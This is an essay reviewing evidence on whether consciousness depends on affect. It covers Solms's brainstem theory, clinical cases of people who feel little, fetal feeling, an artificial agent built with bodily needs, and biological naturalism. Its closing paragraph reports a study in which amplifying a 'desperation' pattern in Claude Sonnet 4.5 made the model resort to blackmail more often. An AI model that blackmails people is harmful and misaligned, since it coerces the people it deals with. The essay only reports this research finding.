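Solms relies on the principle from clinical neurology that if a part of the brain performs a function, completely destroying that part must abolish the function. He argues that destroying the upper brainstem abolishes consciousness, but destroying the cortex does not. In *The Neurobiological Underpinnings of Psychoanalytic Theory and Therapy* (Solms, 2018), he writes that large losses of cortex remove only certain kinds of information, while small injuries to the brainstem's arousal system cause coma.

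The evidence for the second half of this contrast is good. In 1949 Giuseppe Moruzzi and Horace Magoun showed that damaging this system left cats in a coma, and that stimulating it made their cortical electrical activity look like that of a waking animal. In people, Fischer and colleagues (2016) compared brainstem injuries and identified a region specifically associated with coma. Closer To Truth places this region in the upper pons, just below the midbrain, and reports Solms's estimate that it measures about two cubic millimetres.

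Passing Solms's test isn't enough, though. Destroying both optic nerves abolishes sight, but few people would conclude that the optic nerves themselves see. Similarly, a tiny region of the brainstem could be indispensable because it keeps the rest of the brain active. Berlin objects that the loss of consciousness may reflect only the loss of wakefulness, on which the cortex depends. Coenen (2007), another commentator on Merker, accepts that the brainstem is crucial for being awake but thinks that experience also requires the thalamus and cortex.

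Coma raises the same problem as general anaesthesia. Feeling, sight and thought all stop together, perhaps only because each needs arousal. The location of the damage doesn't favour Solms's explanation, because by his own account the smallest area whose destruction abolishes consciousness lies just below the PAG, the structure he gives the central role in affect.

Solms answers that arousal isn't just a level of activity, because being awake feels like something and different states of arousal feel different. He also says that "wakefulness" can mean either the daily cycle in which vegetative patients open and close their eyes or what he calls affective arousal, which adds emotional responses and intentions. This distinction shows that the brainstem must do more than open a person's eyes. But whatever it adds may be something that affect, perception and action all need. To show that it is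 affect in particular, he needs cases in which someone is awake but has lost affect.

### Awake but blank

Damage to the PAG may provide such cases. *When does consciousness arise?*, which Solms co-wrote, draws on several earlier reports. Bailey and Davis destroyed large parts of the PAG on both sides in several mammal species, and nearly all behavioural signs of consciousness disappeared. There are also rare human cases. Motta and colleagues described more limited damage that abolished emotional expression without affecting wakefulness, leaving what they called an "affective blank stare". Closer To Truth cites Panksepp's observation that abolishing intentional behaviour and emotional responses takes less damage in the PAG than anywhere else in the brain.

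This is better evidence for the source claim than coma is, because an awake animal's arousal system is presumably still working to some extent. If the animal has lost its affect and also no longer sees or hears consciously, its perceptions may have depended on affect.

It is hard to tell what a blank-looking animal experiences. The Blob, Smithies's imaginary creature that has sensations but doesn't care about any of them, would also stare blankly, because it would have no reason to turn towards food or away from a threat even if it saw both clearly. A blank stare could therefore mean that an animal has lost all consciousness, as the source claim predicts, or that it still sees but no longer feels. The second possibility would refute the source claim if the damage had stopped the processes that generate affect. Observers who treat emotional responses as the sign of consciousness will always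 conclude that the animal has lost consciousness, which makes their reasoning circular. The same circularity affects much of the research on patients who can't speak.

Knowing exactly which responses disappeared would help. An animal that showed no fear but still followed moving objects with its eyes would be more like the Blob than one that had lost both responses, although eye movements can be unconscious. A human patient who recovered and remembered that period could say whether they had seen the room. Researchers would also have to rule out damage to neighbouring structures. The PAG has dense connections with the arousal system, so a large injury could easily disrupt both.

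Watkins and Rees point out that damage to the superior colliculi on both sides doesn't eliminate a person's awareness. Solms and Merker think the PAG works closely with these structures, which map the animal's surroundings. The finding doesn't undermine Solms's claims about the PAG, since he thinks the colliculi locate opportunities rather than produce feeling. But it's harder to reconcile with Merker's view that changes in what people are conscious of must involve the colliculi.

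### A current that caused despair

Stimulating the brainstem provides evidence about affect in conscious people. In 1999 Bejjani and colleagues reported on a patient with Parkinson's disease who had electrodes deep in the brain. When the current reached the substantia nigra, a midbrain region involved in movement, the patient fell into profound despair within seconds. The despair lifted soon after the current stopped.

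Solms cites this case and the effects of drugs on mood to argue against comparing the brainstem to a power supply. The case is a strong objection to the simplest version of that comparison, because the current changed how the patient felt, not just how awake they were. He also points out that stimulating the area around the PAG produces the most extreme pleasant and unpleasant states known.

The current may still have caused despair by way of the cortex. The substantia nigra connects to many other parts of the brain, and a change in its activity could have altered theirs within seconds. The case therefore shows that the brainstem can control affect, but not that the patient's despair occurred there.

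The case also has little bearing on whether sight or thought depends on affect. The patient stayed conscious while going from feeling reasonably well to feeling terrible and back again, which is consistent with both the source claim and its rivals. It would be more relevant if a current removed all affect from someone who stayed awake and could say whether they saw the room.

### Could a fetus feel?

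If the brainstem is enough for feeling, when feeling begins may depend on when the brainstem matures. In 2026 Solms and two colleagues argued in *When does consciousness arise?* that a fetus probably begins to feel in the last three months of pregnancy. They start from the claim that the arousal system and the PAG together are the minimum a brain needs to feel. Both develop well before most of the cortex, so a fetus could have feelings long before its cortex is mature.

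They report that the first neurons of the arousal system appear at about six to eight weeks. By 19 weeks, the PAG has receptors for several of the brain's chemical messengers, including opioids. Between 23 and 28 weeks, the fetus gradually stops responding to a repeated vibration and starts again when the stimulus changes. They don't think the evidence at this stage supports a strong claim that the fetus feels anything. They find the case stronger after 28 weeks, because the fetus has organised cycles of sleep and waking, takes an interest in new events and withdraws from unpleasant stimuli.

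Other scientists have argued that a fetus can't be conscious because the nerve fibres in its cortex lack insulation. The authors reply that the brain's systems for feeling rely mainly on slow fibres with little or no insulation, even in adults. This answers the objection but doesn't show that fetuses feel anything.

The argument assumes that a sufficiently mature arousal system and PAG are enough for feeling. Cases of coma and blank staring show at most that these structures are necessary. Evidence that they are enough has to come mainly from children with hydranencephaly and animals without a cortex, and there are doubts about whether their emotional behaviour is felt. The structures also have to be working in the right way, since an adult in dreamless sleep has a mature PAG but presumably feels nothing.

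The behavioural evidence is weaker than it looks. Vegetative patients still have cycles of sleep and waking, and Solms himself distinguishes these cycles from affective arousal. Withdrawal from something unpleasant can be a reflex. The cortex is also active before birth, with bursts of electrical activity from about 24 weeks as its connections with the thalamus grow. Someone who thinks consciousness requires the cortex could therefore agree that consciousness begins before birth.

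For the same reason, fetal development doesn't yet support the origin claim. The evidence that fetuses have feelings comes from the same period of development as the evidence that they respond to touch and vibration. To show that feeling comes first, researchers would need signs of conscious feeling before the fetus consciously perceived anything, and no known behaviour distinguishes conscious feeling from conscious perception.

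The authors conclude that doctors should consider pain relief for fetuses and newborns during invasive procedures. That advice can be sound even if their theory is wrong, because it requires only a realistic chance that the patient feels pain. In another commentary on Merker's paper, the paediatrician K. J. S. Anand recalls that surgeons used to operate on newborns without adequate anaesthesia because they wrongly believed newborns couldn't feel pain.

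## Can people who feel almost nothing still be conscious?

The closest real cases to philosophical Vulcans are patients who say they feel nothing. Most of them can still see, hear and answer questions, so opponents of dependence conclude that people can lose affect and remain conscious. Defenders of dependence reply that no known patient has lost all affect, that someone with a blank face can have strong feelings, and that a patient who is distressed at feeling nothing still feels distress. This reply works much better for some conditions than for others.

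### "Complete mental emptiness"

LD was a 26-year-old kitchen aide whose circulation collapsed after a heroin overdose. *Fronto-Subcortical Circuits for Cognition and Motivation* (Riveros, Bakchine and colleagues, 2019) describes his next three years. After 15 days in a coma, LD woke up but neither spoke nor did anything unless someone prompted him. He accepted that he was ill but didn't complain about it. When doctors asked, he said he felt complete mental emptiness. He also said he had no feelings but might have some in an exceptionally intense situation, though the doctors never managed to provoke any.

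Neurologists call this condition loss of psychic self-activation, or athymhormia. It usually follows damage to both sides of the basal ganglia, structures deep in the brain that help start actions. People who have it hardly ever act or think of their own accord, and they lose interest in things they used to enjoy. Unlike paralysis, it lifts for a while when someone prompts them. For example, LD's voice was very faint, but he could speak up briefly if a doctor asked him.

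This makes it easier to tell whether LD was conscious. To say that he had no feelings, he had to hear a question, understand it and consider his own state. Fifteen months after the overdose, he scored 99 on a test of reasoning about visual patterns, where the average is 100. His memory and planning were poor, but he clearly wasn't in a stupor.

Over the next 21 months, his scores for emotional indifference and loss of drive improved by about 75%. He began choosing films and going shopping, and he reported more emotion and mental activity and said he was dreaming again. His score on the visual patterns didn't improve (92), and he named colours slightly more slowly than before. If his sight had faded along with his feelings, we might expect him to have done better on these tests as his feelings came back. But the tests measured what he could do with what he saw, not how it looked to him.

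People who think consciousness depends on affect can point to signs that LD still had some. Doctors rated his anxiety as low, not absent, and he had mild compulsions to count and check things, which in other people often relieve unease. Defenders of this view could also argue that his thoughts and dreams dwindled along with his emotions because all consciousness depends on affect. The usual explanation is that the damaged circuits start thoughts as well as actions. That seems more likely, since a doctor's question got LD thinking but didn't bring back his feelings.

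KD, a 41-year-old man, had a milder condition after strokes in the same part of the brain. Adam, Leff and colleagues (2013) report in *Dopamine reverses reward insensitivity in apathy following globus pallidus lesions* that he lost his job and then couldn't summon the energy to claim unemployment benefit. He had been a keen music listener, but after moving flat he didn't set up his music system because he "couldn't be bothered". His intelligence was normal and he didn't seem depressed. He knew he had changed but didn't seem very worried about it.

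The researchers tested whether rewards still affected KD. In one task, people looked as quickly as they could at a target on the left or right, and earned money only for targets on one side. Healthy men took 206 milliseconds to look at a rewarded target and 219 to look at an unrewarded one. KD took 235 and 236. He evidently saw the targets, but the money made no difference to his speed. In another task, a single dose of levodopa, which the brain turns into dopamine, made him much more willing to take a risk for a larger reward. He later became less apathetic while taking a related drug.

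These results show that KD had largely stopped responding to money, but not that he had stopped enjoying things. He may still have liked things without wanting them. Still, the cases of KD and LD are a problem for the argument that distress at feeling nothing is itself a feeling, because neither was noticeably distressed.

### Awake and silent

*Neurobehavioral Initiation and Motivation Problems After Acquired Brain Injury* (Palmisano, Fasotti and Bertens, 2020) places akinetic mutism at the severe end of the same family of disorders. People with this condition are awake but hardly ever move or speak. They aren't paralysed and may suddenly swat a fly or answer a ringing phone, according to *Differential Diagnosis and Management of Incomplete Locked-In Syndrome after Traumatic Brain Injury*.

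*Deep brain stimulation of the central thalamus restores arousal and motivation* (Arnts, Tewarie and colleagues, 2024) describes a man who developed akinetic mutism after choking on a piece of meat at 29. Eight years later, he kept his eyes open and followed particular people around the room with his gaze. He sometimes obeyed commands after a delay. He didn't speak or eat, and the only emotional reaction he showed was to recoil when nurses washed him or brushed his teeth.

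About 20 minutes after taking zolpidem, normally a sleeping pill, he would start talking and eating, and sometimes he could walk with support. He was cheerful and interested in the people around him. After about two hours he fell silent again. His capacity for affect had therefore survived, even if he wasn't using it while he was mute. The recoiling suggests that he may also have felt discomfort then, though it could have been a reflex.

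Patients who recover could settle whether they had been conscious all along. This man is unlikely to help, because he has amnesia. The best-known account comes from a woman whom Antonio Damasio and Gary Van Hoesen described in 1983. A stroke had left her with akinetic mutism. After she recovered, she said that she had been able to follow conversations but hadn't replied because she had nothing to say. She also said that her mind had been empty, that nothing had mattered, and that her silence hadn't upset her.

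If her memory was accurate, she was conscious of speech and indifferent to it, which is close to the kind of case sought by people who deny that consciousness depends on affect. But this is only one report, and she gave it about a month later. Someone who says that nothing mattered may also mean that they had no strong feelings, rather than no feelings at all. Nobody seems to have asked her whether she had been thirsty or uncomfortable.

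Other silent patients have felt a great deal. People with catatonia, a psychiatric condition, may also stay still and mute for long periods. *Catatonia Psychopathology and Phenomenology in a Large Dataset* collects accounts of what 68 patients were experiencing. Thirteen had felt unable to move, and one felt "locked in". Another was very scared, and later explained that she had sensed a person behind her who wanted to hurt her. Defenders are right that observers can't infer a lack of feeling from a lack of expression. But this doesn't explain away LD or the woman with the stroke, who were describing their own states.

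### People who miss their feelings

Anhedonia, a common symptom of depression, is usually defined as a loss of pleasure. If people with severe anhedonia really felt no pleasure, they would have lost half the range of affect. Schulz, Klaus and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Blunted anticipation, but not consummation, of food rewards in depression* by asking 52 people with depression and 51 healthy people how much they wanted and liked various snacks, first from pictures and then as they inspected and tasted the food.

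People with depression wanted the food about 5 points less than the healthy group did, on a 100-point scale, when they saw only pictures of it. This difference disappeared once the food was in front of them. They liked the food as much as the healthy group did throughout, and it tasted no different to them. People with worse anhedonia also wanted the pictured food less, but they didn't enjoy eating it any less. So at least for small pleasures, many people with anhedonia seem to have trouble looking forward to things rather than enjoying them, which makes them poor examples of people without affect.

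Emotional blunting is broader, because it weakens unpleasant emotions as well as pleasant ones. But it rarely seems to remove them. *Emotional blunting in patients with depression. Part I* reports on 752 people who had all experienced blunting in the previous six weeks. Among the 300 who were in the acute phase of depression, 72% rated their blunting as extremely severe, yet 95% of the 300 reported anxiety. (Some may have been anxious and blunted at different times.)

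People often hate being numb. In *It’s taken away the most fundamental things about being human*, which covers lasting problems after taking SSRIs, one man says he stopped feeling anything for his girlfriend almost overnight, and calls this "really horrible". Another says he is walking around like a statue, and chuckles. In interviews for *The phenomenological model of depression*, people with severe depression similarly spoke of petrification and of having concrete in their veins. But they also called the experience grim and sad, and one woman spoke of her pain in the mornings.

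The simplest explanation is that these people have lost many of their feelings and feel awful about it. When they say that they can't feel anything, they probably mean that they can't feel love, joy or grief. But they may instead be judging that their loss is terrible without feeling terrible, as people do when they read about an earthquake that happened centuries ago. Someone who remembers loving his girlfriend could call the loss of that feeling horrible in this way, and so could a Vulcan. We can't tell which is happening from the word "horrible" alone, but a person who also can't sleep for worry is presumably feeling something.

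### The world behind a wall

In depersonalization, people feel detached from their own thoughts, emotions and bodies, as if watching themselves from outside, and their surroundings often seem unreal. *Emotional Experience and Awareness of Self* reports that people with the disorder almost always complain of reduced emotion too. The numbness can extend to pain, hunger, thirst and disgust, according to *Abnormal cardiovascular sympathetic and parasympathetic responses to physical and emotional stimuli*. This makes the condition especially relevant to Solms and Damasio's view that consciousness begins with feelings like hunger and thirst.

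Michal, Koechel and colleagues (2013), in *Depersonalization Disorder*, played six-second recordings of pleasant, unpleasant and neutral sounds to 22 people with the disorder and 15 other patients. They measured changes in the skin's electrical conductance, which rises with sweating when a person is aroused. People with depersonalization rated the emotional sounds as more neutral than the other patients did, but their skin responded more strongly.

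They may have had feelings that they didn't recognise as their own. *Pain Asymbolia as Depersonalization for Pain Experience* quotes a patient who said he felt anger only "from the outside", through its effects on his body. Or their bodies may have reacted without any feeling, since sweating doesn't require one. Other experiments, however, have found weaker bodily responses in depersonalization. *Neurovisceral phenotypes in the expression of psychiatric symptoms* describes two people with panic disorder who became depersonalized while researchers were recording their skin responses, which then went flat.

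People with this disorder haven't lost all their feelings. The two groups in the experiment by Michal and colleagues reported similar levels of anxiety and depression. In larger series of patients, just over 40% also had an anxiety disorder, according to *Co-occurrence of dissociation and anxiety and depressive disorders in adults*.

Many patients with depersonalization say that their perception changes as affect falls, which is also a problem for opponents of dependence, who tend to assume that it stays the same. In the nineteenth century, the German psychiatrist Wilhelm Griesinger described melancholic patients who could see and hear but felt as if there were a wall between them and the world. *Narrative or self-feeling?* quotes them as saying, "The object does not reach me." So affect may contribute to ordinary perception, perhaps by making things seem real or close. But a person can lose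 that sense and still consciously see a chair. If sight itself depended on affect, we would expect these patients to say that the chair was disappearing, not that it seemed far away.

### Pain that doesn't matter

Some people lose only the unpleasantness of pain. In 1928 Paul Schilder and Erwin Stengel described a patient with brain damage who could tell sharp objects from blunt ones but seemed indifferent to pain. Doctors call this pain asymbolia. *Deep Brain Stimulation of the Posterior Insula in Chronic Pain* (Bergeron, Obaid and colleagues, 2021) counts about 30 reported cases. In 1988 Berthier and others described six more patients who could identify a stimulus as painful but hardly reacted to it. All six had damage that included the insula.

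These cases suggest that the sensation of pain can occur without its unpleasantness. If so, what Jacobson calls the hurting isn't an essential part of the sensation, and a defender of universal valence has to say that the remaining sensation is still slightly unpleasant, or even pleasant. But the evidence is weak. The patient from 1928 had trouble understanding speech, so it's hard to know what they felt. Feinstein and colleagues point out that Berthier tested his patients soon after their strokes, that the damage often extended beyond the insula, and that nobody has since replicated the finding in people with insula damage.

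The philosopher Colin Klein instead interprets asymbolia as a kind of depersonalization that affects only pain, a view that *Pain suffering and the self* discusses. The patient recognises the pain but no longer identifies with it as their own, so it doesn't seem worth caring about. On either interpretation, a person can be conscious of a pain that doesn't trouble them. Neither bears directly on the capacity claim, because these patients had lost their reaction to pain but could still have other feelings.

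Jo Cameron, who lives in Scotland, has felt little pain or fear all her life. Doctors noticed this when she was 66 and needed almost no pain relief after a hand operation that is normally very painful. Habib, Okorokov and colleagues (2019), in *Microdeletion in a FAAH pseudogene identified in a patient*, traced her condition to two genetic variants. Together they seem to slow the breakdown of anandamide, a substance the body makes that acts on the same receptors as cannabis. She often burns herself and notices only when she smells her flesh burning. She scored zero on questionnaires for anxiety and depression, and said she hadn't panicked even in a recent car accident.

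Nobody doubts that Cameron is conscious. She is talkative, happy and optimistic, and very hot chillies give her only a "pleasant glow". Her case is strong evidence that a person can be conscious without much pain or fear. But it doesn't show that she has no unpleasant feelings, since she once rated her pain after an operation at 1 out of 10, and a dose of morphine left her severely nauseous for two days.

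Cameron's case and that of someone who has lost most pleasure don't together show that people can be conscious with neither pleasant nor unpleasant feelings. Consciousness might require at least one of the two, just as a person can survive losing either kidney but not both.

### Is calm a feeling?

Healthy people sometimes report states with hardly any content, let alone emotion. Experienced meditators describe "pure awareness", in which they are awake and aware, but not aware of anything in particular. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger thinks this may be the simplest form of consciousness, and his working hypothesis is that it contains no affect. In *The Minimal Phenomenal Experience questionnaire (MPE-92M)*, Gamma and Metzinger (2021) analysed 1,403 responses from meditators, who were asked to choose one such experience and answer 92 questions about it on scales from 0 to 100.

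On average, the meditators gave their highest ratings to questions about wellbeing and relaxation, and their lowest to whether they had been in pain. Gamma and Metzinger think pure awareness isn't itself an emotional state but often brings on emotions such as joy, gratitude or a subtle bliss like an "invisible smile". If they're right, the ratings needn't refute the hypothesis, even though relaxation is pleasant.

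Calm is an affect if it means a pleasant feeling of peace, but not if it means only that nothing is bothering someone. The meditators in the survey seem to have mostly meant the pleasant feeling, since those who gave high ratings for feeling relaxed and at peace also tended to report bliss and a subtly positive mood. These ratings had almost no correlation with a group of questions about thoughts and emotions, which makes sense if people use "emotion" for episodes like anger or joy but not for quiet contentment. Someone who says they had no emotions while meditating may therefore still have felt good.

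The averages don't rule out that some of the 1,403 participants felt neither good nor bad. But the survey isn't precise enough to identify such people with much confidence. It included two almost identical questions about whether the experience was "radiant", and about half the participants gave answers that differed by more than 10 points. Participants also answered from memory, and their pleasure at having reached a prized state may have coloured it.

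*A cross-sectional survey on depersonalization/derealization and meditation-induced alterations of the self* (Pons, Galante and colleagues, 2026) compared 60 people who had felt depersonalized because of meditation with 61 who had felt it for other reasons, such as stress or trauma. The two groups reported similar numbness, but the meditators found the experience more pleasant. In each group, 69% of those who answered said the experience had been neutral at least some of the time. This is further evidence against the universal-valence claim (but not the capacity claim), though the participants may have overlooked faint feelings.

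### What would settle it

These cases make it fairly clear that people can see, hear and think consciously with very little affect. This is some evidence that consciousness can exist without affect, since otherwise we might expect sight to fade as feelings did. But it isn't decisive, because a trace of affect may be enough to sustain sight, just as a watch keeps good time until its battery is almost flat.

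To refute the capacity claim, researchers would need a person who couldn't feel even a trace of emotion or sensation as pleasant or unpleasant. Asking the person wouldn't be enough, since even LD said he might feel something in an intense situation. Researchers would have to try strong stimuli, such as the ice water that Roger found so unpleasant, thirst, breathlessness, a favourite food and good news. The case would be more convincing if the person's skin and heart didn't respond either. Otherwise, a defender could say that the person had feelings they didn't recognise, as people with depersonalization may. The loss would also have to be lasting. The man who took zolpidem showed no emotion for years, but he could still be cheerful for two hours at a time.

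The same person would have to be conscious of emotionally neutral things, such as faint gratings. If researchers prompted them to say what they saw, a defender of the view that consciousness depends on affect might object that nobody answers a question without some interest, so the prompt must create some affect. But this objection holds only if people can't be motivated without feeling anything, which is one of the points in dispute.

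Even this person wouldn't refute the source claim if their PAG still worked. LD's and KD's main injuries were in the basal ganglia, so Solms could say that their brainstems still generated affect but that it no longer drove their thoughts and actions.

The strongest evidence that consciousness depends on affect would be a patient whose conscious sight came and went with their affect while they stayed equally awake. In akinetic mutism, zolpidem can restore a patient's emotions within minutes, but it also restores speech and movement. If the patient described the room only after taking the drug, researchers couldn't tell whether it had restored their conscious sight or only their ability to talk about what they saw.

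## Could building a machine with needs settle the matter?

Engineers can switch off one process in a machine and leave the others running, which isn't possible in a patient. Solms and his team in Cape Town are trying to build a simple artificial agent that has feelings, and he regards this as a test of his theory. In PRISM's *Mark Solms* (2025), an interview for a podcast about machine consciousness, he cites the physicist Richard Feynman's principle that if you can't create something, you don't understand it.

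### An agent with three needs

In September 2026, Solms and colleagues described their agent, a program that moves around a simulated world and has to meet three needs to stay "alive". It can't make up for a shortage of one thing with plenty of another. A boundary known as a Markov blanket separates the agent from its simulated body as well as from the world. At each step, a few imprecise signals come in through this boundary and the agent's chosen action goes out. The agent has no direct access to the true state of its body, so it has to infer that state from the signals.

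Like the animals in Solms's theory, the machine then prioritizes one need and handles the rest with fixed routines. As it acts, it compares what happens with what it predicted and changes its plan if necessary.

Grimbly, Kuske and colleagues (2026), in *Two Routes to Interoceptive Prioritisation*, give the details of a related agent from the same team. Its world is a grid of 36 squares, one with food and one with water. Hunger and thirst get worse at every step. The agent has to go underwater to drink, which uses up its oxygen, and it recovers oxygen only on land. It dies if any of the three runs out. It considers every plan up to three steps ahead and favours those with a low expected free energy, G:

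G = risk + ambiguity

Risk is how far the signals the agent expects differ from those it is set up to prefer. Ambiguity is how little the expected signals would reveal about its true condition. A plan scores well if it will probably bring the agent what it needs and leave it fairly sure of its condition.

Solms and colleagues identify the agent's affect with its changing confidence that it will survive, which is the "felt uncertainty" of Solms's theory. But they mention in a footnote that the current agent doesn't represent its own uncertainty. The uncertainty is only a property of its beliefs, just as a forecast of a 50% chance of rain is less certain than one of 95%. It influences what the agent does, but it's unclear why the agent would feel it.

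### Zebrafish and cocaine

The agent can't talk, so the team needed a test that doesn't rely on speech. In 2024, 27 invited researchers on animal and artificial consciousness, including Solms and Merker, met for a conference in Kathmandu. In a straw poll, they chose hedonic place preference as the single test that gives the most compelling evidence that a non-human agent is conscious.

In ordinary place preference, an animal spends more time where it has found food. The hedonic version replaces the food with a drug that produces pleasure in people but has no nutritional value. Zebrafish come to prefer the side of a tank where they have received cocaine or morphine. They can't have evolved to look for cocaine, so one might conclude that they go back because they like how it feels.

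This conclusion is less secure than it looks. Solms and colleagues accept that an animal could learn to return to food without feeling anything. If so, some unconscious mechanism must strengthen whatever behaviour led to the food, and a drug might trigger that mechanism directly. A fish might also want a drug without liking it. Solms and colleagues themselves say that this test isn't the best just because it won an informal poll.

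### How the agent could fool itself

They predict that their agent would pass a version of the test. Suppose a signal has always meant relief from thirst, and the researchers make one location produce the signal without the relief. When the agent encounters the signal, it infers that it has a chance to reduce its thirst, so it prioritizes thirst, perhaps wrongly, and stays nearby or keeps coming back. It estimates that its condition is improving, although its simulated body is getting drier. Eventually its thirst becomes so severe that other signals outweigh the misleading one, and it stops going there.

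A made-up example shows why imprecise signals matter. Suppose the agent starts out 80% confident that the place relieves its thirst, which is odds of 4 to 1. Its body then produces readings that suggest otherwise, but each is only twice as likely if the place doesn't relieve thirst as if it does. The agent's confidence falls to 67% after one reading, 50% after two and 33% after three. If each reading were 20 times as likely when the place doesn't relieve thirst, the agent's confidence would fall to 17% after the first, and it would probably leave at once.

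This differs somewhat from the zebrafish experiment, where cocaine was new to the fish and the drug itself made the place attractive. The agent would be returning because of a signal that used to come with water. If an animal can learn where food is without consciousness, its slowness to unlearn this isn't much evidence of feeling. The test would be closer to the zebrafish experiment if the misleading signal came from inside the agent's simulated body and indicated a relief that hadn't occurred.

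Solms and colleagues don't report that the agent has taken the test. They write "we predict" and discuss "putative results". In the 2025 interview, Solms said he expected the agent to pass some of the core tests for feeling within three to five years.

### What the agents have done so far

The team has published results from two related agents, neither of which took the place preference test. In the first experiments, reported in August in *Interoceptive Attention as Dynamic Homeostatic Prioritization in a Foraging Agent*, Grimbly, Kuske and colleagues (2026) tested whether it helps an agent to sense its most urgent need more accurately. One agent received correct signals about each bodily variable 65% of the time. Another received correct signals 90% of the time about whichever need it judged most urgent and 57% of the time about the others, so the total accuracy was the same. The second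 agent survived 41% of its trials and the first 20%. An agent that sensed its *least* urgent need most accurately did worse than either.

The researchers also tried turning food into poison just as the agent reached it. When this happened 2% of the time, the agent that focused on its most urgent need survived 56% of trials, compared with 22% for the other agent. At 10%, the survival rates were 8% and 4%. This is a little like a signal that no longer means relief, but the researchers measured survival, not whether the agents kept returning to places where food had turned into poison.

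In the second set of experiments, reported in October, Grimbly and colleagues compared sharper sensing with a different way of prioritising, in which the agent's preference for water grows as it gets thirstier. An agent with neither feature survived for 56% of an episode on average. Sharper sensing raised this to 83%, stronger preferences to 67%, and the two together to 94%. The improvement from stronger preferences alone could have been due to chance, though they did help on average across 72 further maps.

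These results support Solms's view that a creature with several needs benefits from concentrating on the most urgent one. They say much less about feeling, and neither paper claims that the agents feel anything. Grimbly and colleagues point out that an animal's behaviour doesn't reveal which mechanism it uses to set priorities. They also varied the accuracy of bodily signals, whereas Solms and colleagues identify affect with confidence in surviving. ("Precision" in these experiments means the probability that a signal is correct, not the inverse of its variance.)

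### Two zombies

Solms and colleagues conclude that passing the place preference test wouldn't show that their agent feels anything. They imagine two zombies, or agents without feelings. The first has no felt uncertainty, so it detects that the "cocaine" location offers no nutrition and stops going there. The second has no felt uncertainty either, but a faulty sensor registers the cocaine as nutritious. This zombie keeps going back until it runs out of fuel, and so passes the test.

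Since a zombie can pass the test, they argue that researchers should examine the mechanism behind the behaviour. They think the test is unnecessary if the mechanism is right, because an agent that is pushed away from its preferred state and has to infer its condition under uncertainty may already feel something. Sanyal's *ReCoN-Ipsundrum* (2026) supports the argument for examining mechanisms with a working program. A version with an affect component stayed cautious after a simulated pain for far longer than one without it (90 compared with 5 on Sanyal's measure). Sanyal takes this to illustrate that engineers can build in the supposed signs of consciousness, so researchers need evidence about mechanisms as well as behaviour.

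They're right about the test, but the first zombie also raises a doubt about the mechanism. It seems to differ from the agent mainly in having better information. In the example with invented numbers, more accurate readings would make the agent behave just like this zombie, and it's hard to see why they would also take away its feelings. A toothache still hurts after a dentist explains exactly what is wrong. Solms and colleagues reply that an agent with perfect access to reality would have no subjective point of view, because its view couldn't differ from reality. But a robot vacuum cleaner can be wrong about how much charge it has left, and few people would say that this gives it a point of view in the relevant sense.

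Examining the mechanism also helps only if we already know which mechanisms produce feeling. Someone who accepts Solms's theory could conclude, before anyone switches the agent on, that it will have feelings, while someone who rejects the theory will see a program with a mistaken estimate of its thirst. Solms and colleagues answer that addictive drugs hijack a reward signal in people too, and nobody concludes that addicts feel nothing. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks having a mechanism rules out feelings. But we believe addicts have feelings because they can tell us about them and are built like us, and neither is true of the agent.

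### What success would show

If everyone came to agree that the agent feels thirsty, that would show that a mechanism of this kind is enough for feeling, even without a brainstem, and it would strongly support Solms's account of what affect is. It still wouldn't show that consciousness depends on affect, since some other mechanism might produce conscious sight or thought in a machine that felt nothing. A place preference test couldn't identify such a machine, an artificial Vulcan, because it would get no pleasure from any place and so might well fail the test however vividly it saw the grid.

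To test the capacity claim, engineers would have to build a machine that could perceive but had no affect, and then find out whether it was conscious. They could build one by removing the needs from an agent with a camera. But to find out whether it was conscious, they would need a sign of consciousness independent of affect, and researchers don't agree on one for machines. When an interviewer asked Solms whether a being could have thoughts and perceptions without affect, he conceded that it was logically possible but said there was no evidence for it. Building a machine that feels wouldn't provide evidence either way.

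### Nothing gets wet in a simulated storm

Seth shares Solms's emphasis on the body but doubts that a computer program could have feelings. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, Seth (2025) defends biological naturalism, the view that only living things can be conscious, though perhaps not all of them are. He points out that nothing gets wet inside a computer that simulates a rainstorm. Simulating something is guaranteed to produce the real thing only if computation is enough for it, as it is for playing chess. Seth thinks we have no good reason to assume that computation is enough for consciousness.

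Someone might object that simulated rain would feel wet to a simulated person, and that thirst might likewise be real for Solms's agent. Seth replies that this assumes a computation can have experiences, which is the point in dispute.

Seth's positive argument is that living things have to keep themselves going at every level. A cell constantly regenerates its own parts, which biologists call autopoiesis, whereas a car factory produces cars and not itself. Even a neuron may fire partly to prevent a damaging build-up of chemicals. He therefore doubts that we can separate what a brain does from the living material that does it. By contrast, Solms's agent "dies" when a number in a program crosses a limit, which does not damage the computer.

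Solms and colleagues respond that the principles Seth relies on, such as homeostasis, don't require any particular material. They add that Seth concedes a physical robot could have real energy needs. Seth also thinks artificial consciousness becomes more plausible as machines become more like living things. Solms eventually wants to put his agent's design into a robot. A robot that had to find its own power would meet part of Seth's objection, but it still wouldn't regenerate its own parts. Solms and colleagues cite work by Friston as proof that engineers can produce autopoiesis too, but that work was a computer simulation, so Seth could make the same objection.

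It's less clear why regenerating one's own parts should matter for consciousness. Eric Schwitzgebel complains in *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?* that biological naturalists don't always make clear which property computers lack or why it matters. Kleiner says in *Defining Biological Naturalism* that most of the properties Seth discusses might not be unique to living things. Godfrey-Smith (2025), in *Biological Naturalism Without the Primacy of Prediction*, is sympathetic to the biological view but thinks Seth's ambitious use of predictive processing, a framework close to Solms's own, is probably a mistake. McClelland (2024) argues in *Agnosticism About Artificial Consciousness* that both sides overestimate what the evidence shows, and that seems true of Solms's agent. Whether its thirst is real depends on whether computation is enough for feeling, and the results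 from the grid aren't evidence either way.

Biological naturalism doesn't settle whether consciousness depends on affect either. An animal that could see but felt nothing good or bad would still be alive, so the view allows for living Vulcans. Seth speculates that a formless feeling of being alive may underlie all other experience, but biological naturalism doesn't imply this.

### Looking for valence in language models

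Solms thinks large language models aren't conscious, because they lack nearly all the features he considers necessary for feeling, including needs of their own. Other researchers have nonetheless looked for valence in them. *Do bots feel bad?* (Williams, 2026) reviews three studies of *functional* valence, meaning states that play the role of pleasant and unpleasant states whether or not anyone experiences them.

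In the first study, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic had the model Claude Sonnet 4.5 read stories about 171 emotions and recorded the internal activity that went with each. The main dimension along which these patterns varied correlated strongly (0.81) with people's ratings of how pleasant the emotions are. When the researchers strengthened the pattern for desperation, the model used blackmail more often. But the model used the same patterns for the emotions of users and fictional characters, so the patterns may represent emotions in general rather than being the model's own emotions.

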